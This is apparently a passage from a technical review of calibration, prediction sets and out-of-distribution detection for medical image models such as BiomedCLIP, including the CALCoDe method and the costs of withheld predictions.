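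Akhtar and Tanveer's method, CALCoDe, combines the two approaches. It first flags classes whose localised coverage falls below 90% on a separate validation set, and classes with too few cases to judge. It then uses new labelled images to set a separate threshold for each flagged class. CALCoDe applies the more lenient of the localised threshold and the class's own, so the extra step can add a flagged disease to a list but never remove one. It also withholds predictions for images that look too different from the hospital's earlier ones.

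They calibrated it on HAM10000 and tested it on ISIC 2019, a collection with different image sources and disease frequencies. These are the results for BiomedCLIP:

| Method | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average list length | Images withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS, one threshold | 91.2% | 19.5% | 5.23 | 0% |
| LATA without its second component | 93.6% | 20.4% | 5.68 | 0% |
| Localised threshold | 95.5% | 74.1% | 5.75 | 0% |
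| Separate threshold for each class | 94.7% | 92.8% | 5.90 | 0% |
| CALCoDe | 98.8% | 97.0% | 6.27 | 20.3% |

With one threshold, a hospital would have seen 91% coverage overall, even though four out of five lists for the worst class left out the correct diagnosis. CALCoDe prevented this, and its worst-class coverage also stayed above 95% for the original CLIP, MedSigLIP and another medical model, PubMedCLIP. However, 79% of its lists across the four models named all seven conditions, so they could not help a doctor narrow down the diagnosis. Separate thresholds for each class did nearly as well for BiomedCLIP without withholding any predictions, but worst-class coverage was only 75% to 79% for the other three models.

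On PAD-UFES-20, which contains clinical photographs rather than skin-microscope close-ups, CALCoDe withheld 83% of BiomedCLIP's predictions. The remaining predictions listed an average of 4.98 of the five conditions. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that adjusting thresholds can't separate diseases if the image embeddings don't capture the differences between them.

Sharma and Dutta found the same pattern in general models in August 2026. They calibrated CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs, then tested them on sketches of the same objects. Overall coverage fell only to about 86%, but between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. If the true coverage of each class were 90%, few if any classes would fall below 70% by chance with 50 sketches per class.

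No measurement on the photographs identified which classes would have low coverage on sketches. For CLIP, a class's coverage on sketches correlated at 0.70 with its accuracy on sketches, but only at 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Conf-OT brought overall coverage back to about 90% but left the worst class at zero. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% lifted CLIP's worst class to only 31%, with prediction sets averaging 453 of the 1,000 classes. Fitting a separate threshold for each class on labelled sketches raised it to 75%, so a hospital would probably need labelled cases of each disease from its own scanners.

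### Images that fit none of the classes

A prediction set can contain only the classes given to the classifier. If a patient has a different disease, every possible set is wrong, and the coverage figure usually excludes such patients. In the ISIC 2019 test, 2,212 of the 8,238 images showed conditions outside the seven classes. CALCoDe withheld about 1,670 predictions for BiomedCLIP, so at least 540 of the 2,212 images must have received a prediction set that couldn't include the correct diagnosis.

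The softmax can't reveal these cases because it uses only the differences between the cosines. In the earlier example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung with cosines of 0.21 for pneumonia and 0.19 for effusion got the same probabilities as one with cosines of 0.30 and 0.28.

Software that flags unfamiliar images, a task called out-of-distribution detection, can use several other scores:

- The largest cosine is the simplest. It would separate the two X-rays, with 0.30 against 0.21.
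- Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) takes the largest softmax value, with a temperature chosen for this purpose. It works if an unfamiliar image matches all the classes about equally badly. With two prompts it depends only on the gap between the cosines, so it can't separate the X-rays at any temperature.
- Negative labels are extra texts for things outside the list. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on this approach. If the second X-ray has a cosine of 0.25 with "collapsed lung", pneumonia and effusion together keep only 2% of the probability. But someone has to include a text close to the missing disease.

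The largest cosine works well for detecting unfamiliar photographs, with an average AUC of 0.90 for a large CLIP model in *ClusterMine* (2025). This AUC is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) reports the first systematic tests on medical models. Each test had two listed classes, such as a normal retina and diabetic retinopathy. The unfamiliar images showed an unlisted disease such as glaucoma, the listed classes in a different kind of image such as CT instead of X-ray, or everyday scenes from ImageNet. The table gives the AUC of MCM for the model that best recognised the listed classes in each field.

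| Images and model | Unlisted disease | Different kind of image | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, FLAIR | 0.539 | 0.424 | 0.764 |
| Chest X-rays, UniMed-CLIP | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.629 |
| Tissue, QuiltNet | 0.559 | 0.398 | 0.519 |

Results for unlisted diseases are barely better than guessing. Although FLAIR separated normal retinas from diabetic ones with an AUC of 0.943, performing well on the listed diseases didn't help it detect others. Using only two prompts probably hurt MCM's results, but the largest cosine did even worse for FLAIR and UniMed-CLIP, with AUCs of 0.403 and 0.440. A retina with glaucoma may match the prompts as well as a listed case does, since both are retinas.

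An AUC of 0.54 has almost no practical use. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 5% of ordinary patients would flag only about 7% of those with an unlisted disease.

Ju and colleagues also had ChatGPT write more detailed prompts that described signs of disease, the type of image and the organ. With five levels of detail, FLAIR's AUC for different kinds of retina image rose from 0.424 to 0.877. But with one level, UniMed-CLIP's AUC for everyday photographs fell from 0.629 to 0.133, so the model's confidence was usually higher for a photograph than for a chest X-ray. Using CoOp to learn prompts from 50 labelled images per class raised the AUC for unlisted diseases to between 0.67 and 0.76, but no method worked best in every case.

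### What a withheld prediction costs

When a model withholds a prediction, a clinician has to read the case unaided. This can be a sensible division of labour. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) describes a mammography system that handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to radiologists. The benefit depends on whether the model's confidence is lower when its predictions are wrong.

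In the tuberculosis test, a clinic that accepted "normal" without review whenever BiomedCLIP gave it more than 0.98 would have missed the same 28 or so patients with tuberculosis, even though clinicians would have read 89 of the 199 X-rays. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) warns of the same danger in clinical models that combine several kinds of data. When calibration differs between classes, a confidence rule can accept the model's predictions on hard or rare cases and refer the easy ones for review.

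The number of referrals is also hard to predict. Akhtar and Tanveer set CALCoDe to withhold about 5% of predictions on familiar images, but with BiomedCLIP it withheld 20% on ISIC 2019 and 83% on PAD-UFES-20. A clinic with 1,000 images a week that had planned for 50 referrals could have 830 after changing its camera.

When the prediction set for a yes-or-no question contains both answers, the case is in effect referred to a clinician. Akhtar and Tanveer tested whether models could find cancer in lymph node tissue from a hospital that had supplied no calibration images. With a simpler version of CALCoDe, BiomedCLIP left 79% of the images to a pathologist and was correct on 92% of the rest. MedSigLIP left 99.7% to a pathologist and was correct on only 11.5% of the rest.

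Whether withholding a prediction is worthwhile depends on how much worse an omitted diagnosis is than a referral. Akhtar and Tanveer compared CALCoDe with an existing localised method that never withholds a prediction. When the penalty for an omitted diagnosis was ten times that for a referral, CALCoDe had an average penalty of 1.10, compared with 1.46 for the existing method. When it was only twice as large, CALCoDe's average rose to 2.01, while the existing method's was still 1.46.

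These calculations assume that clinicians judge a referred case as well as they would any other. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) casts doubt on this, although its AI was not a CLIP-style model. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians were told so and decided on treatment themselves. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong AI advice overall, but also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated.
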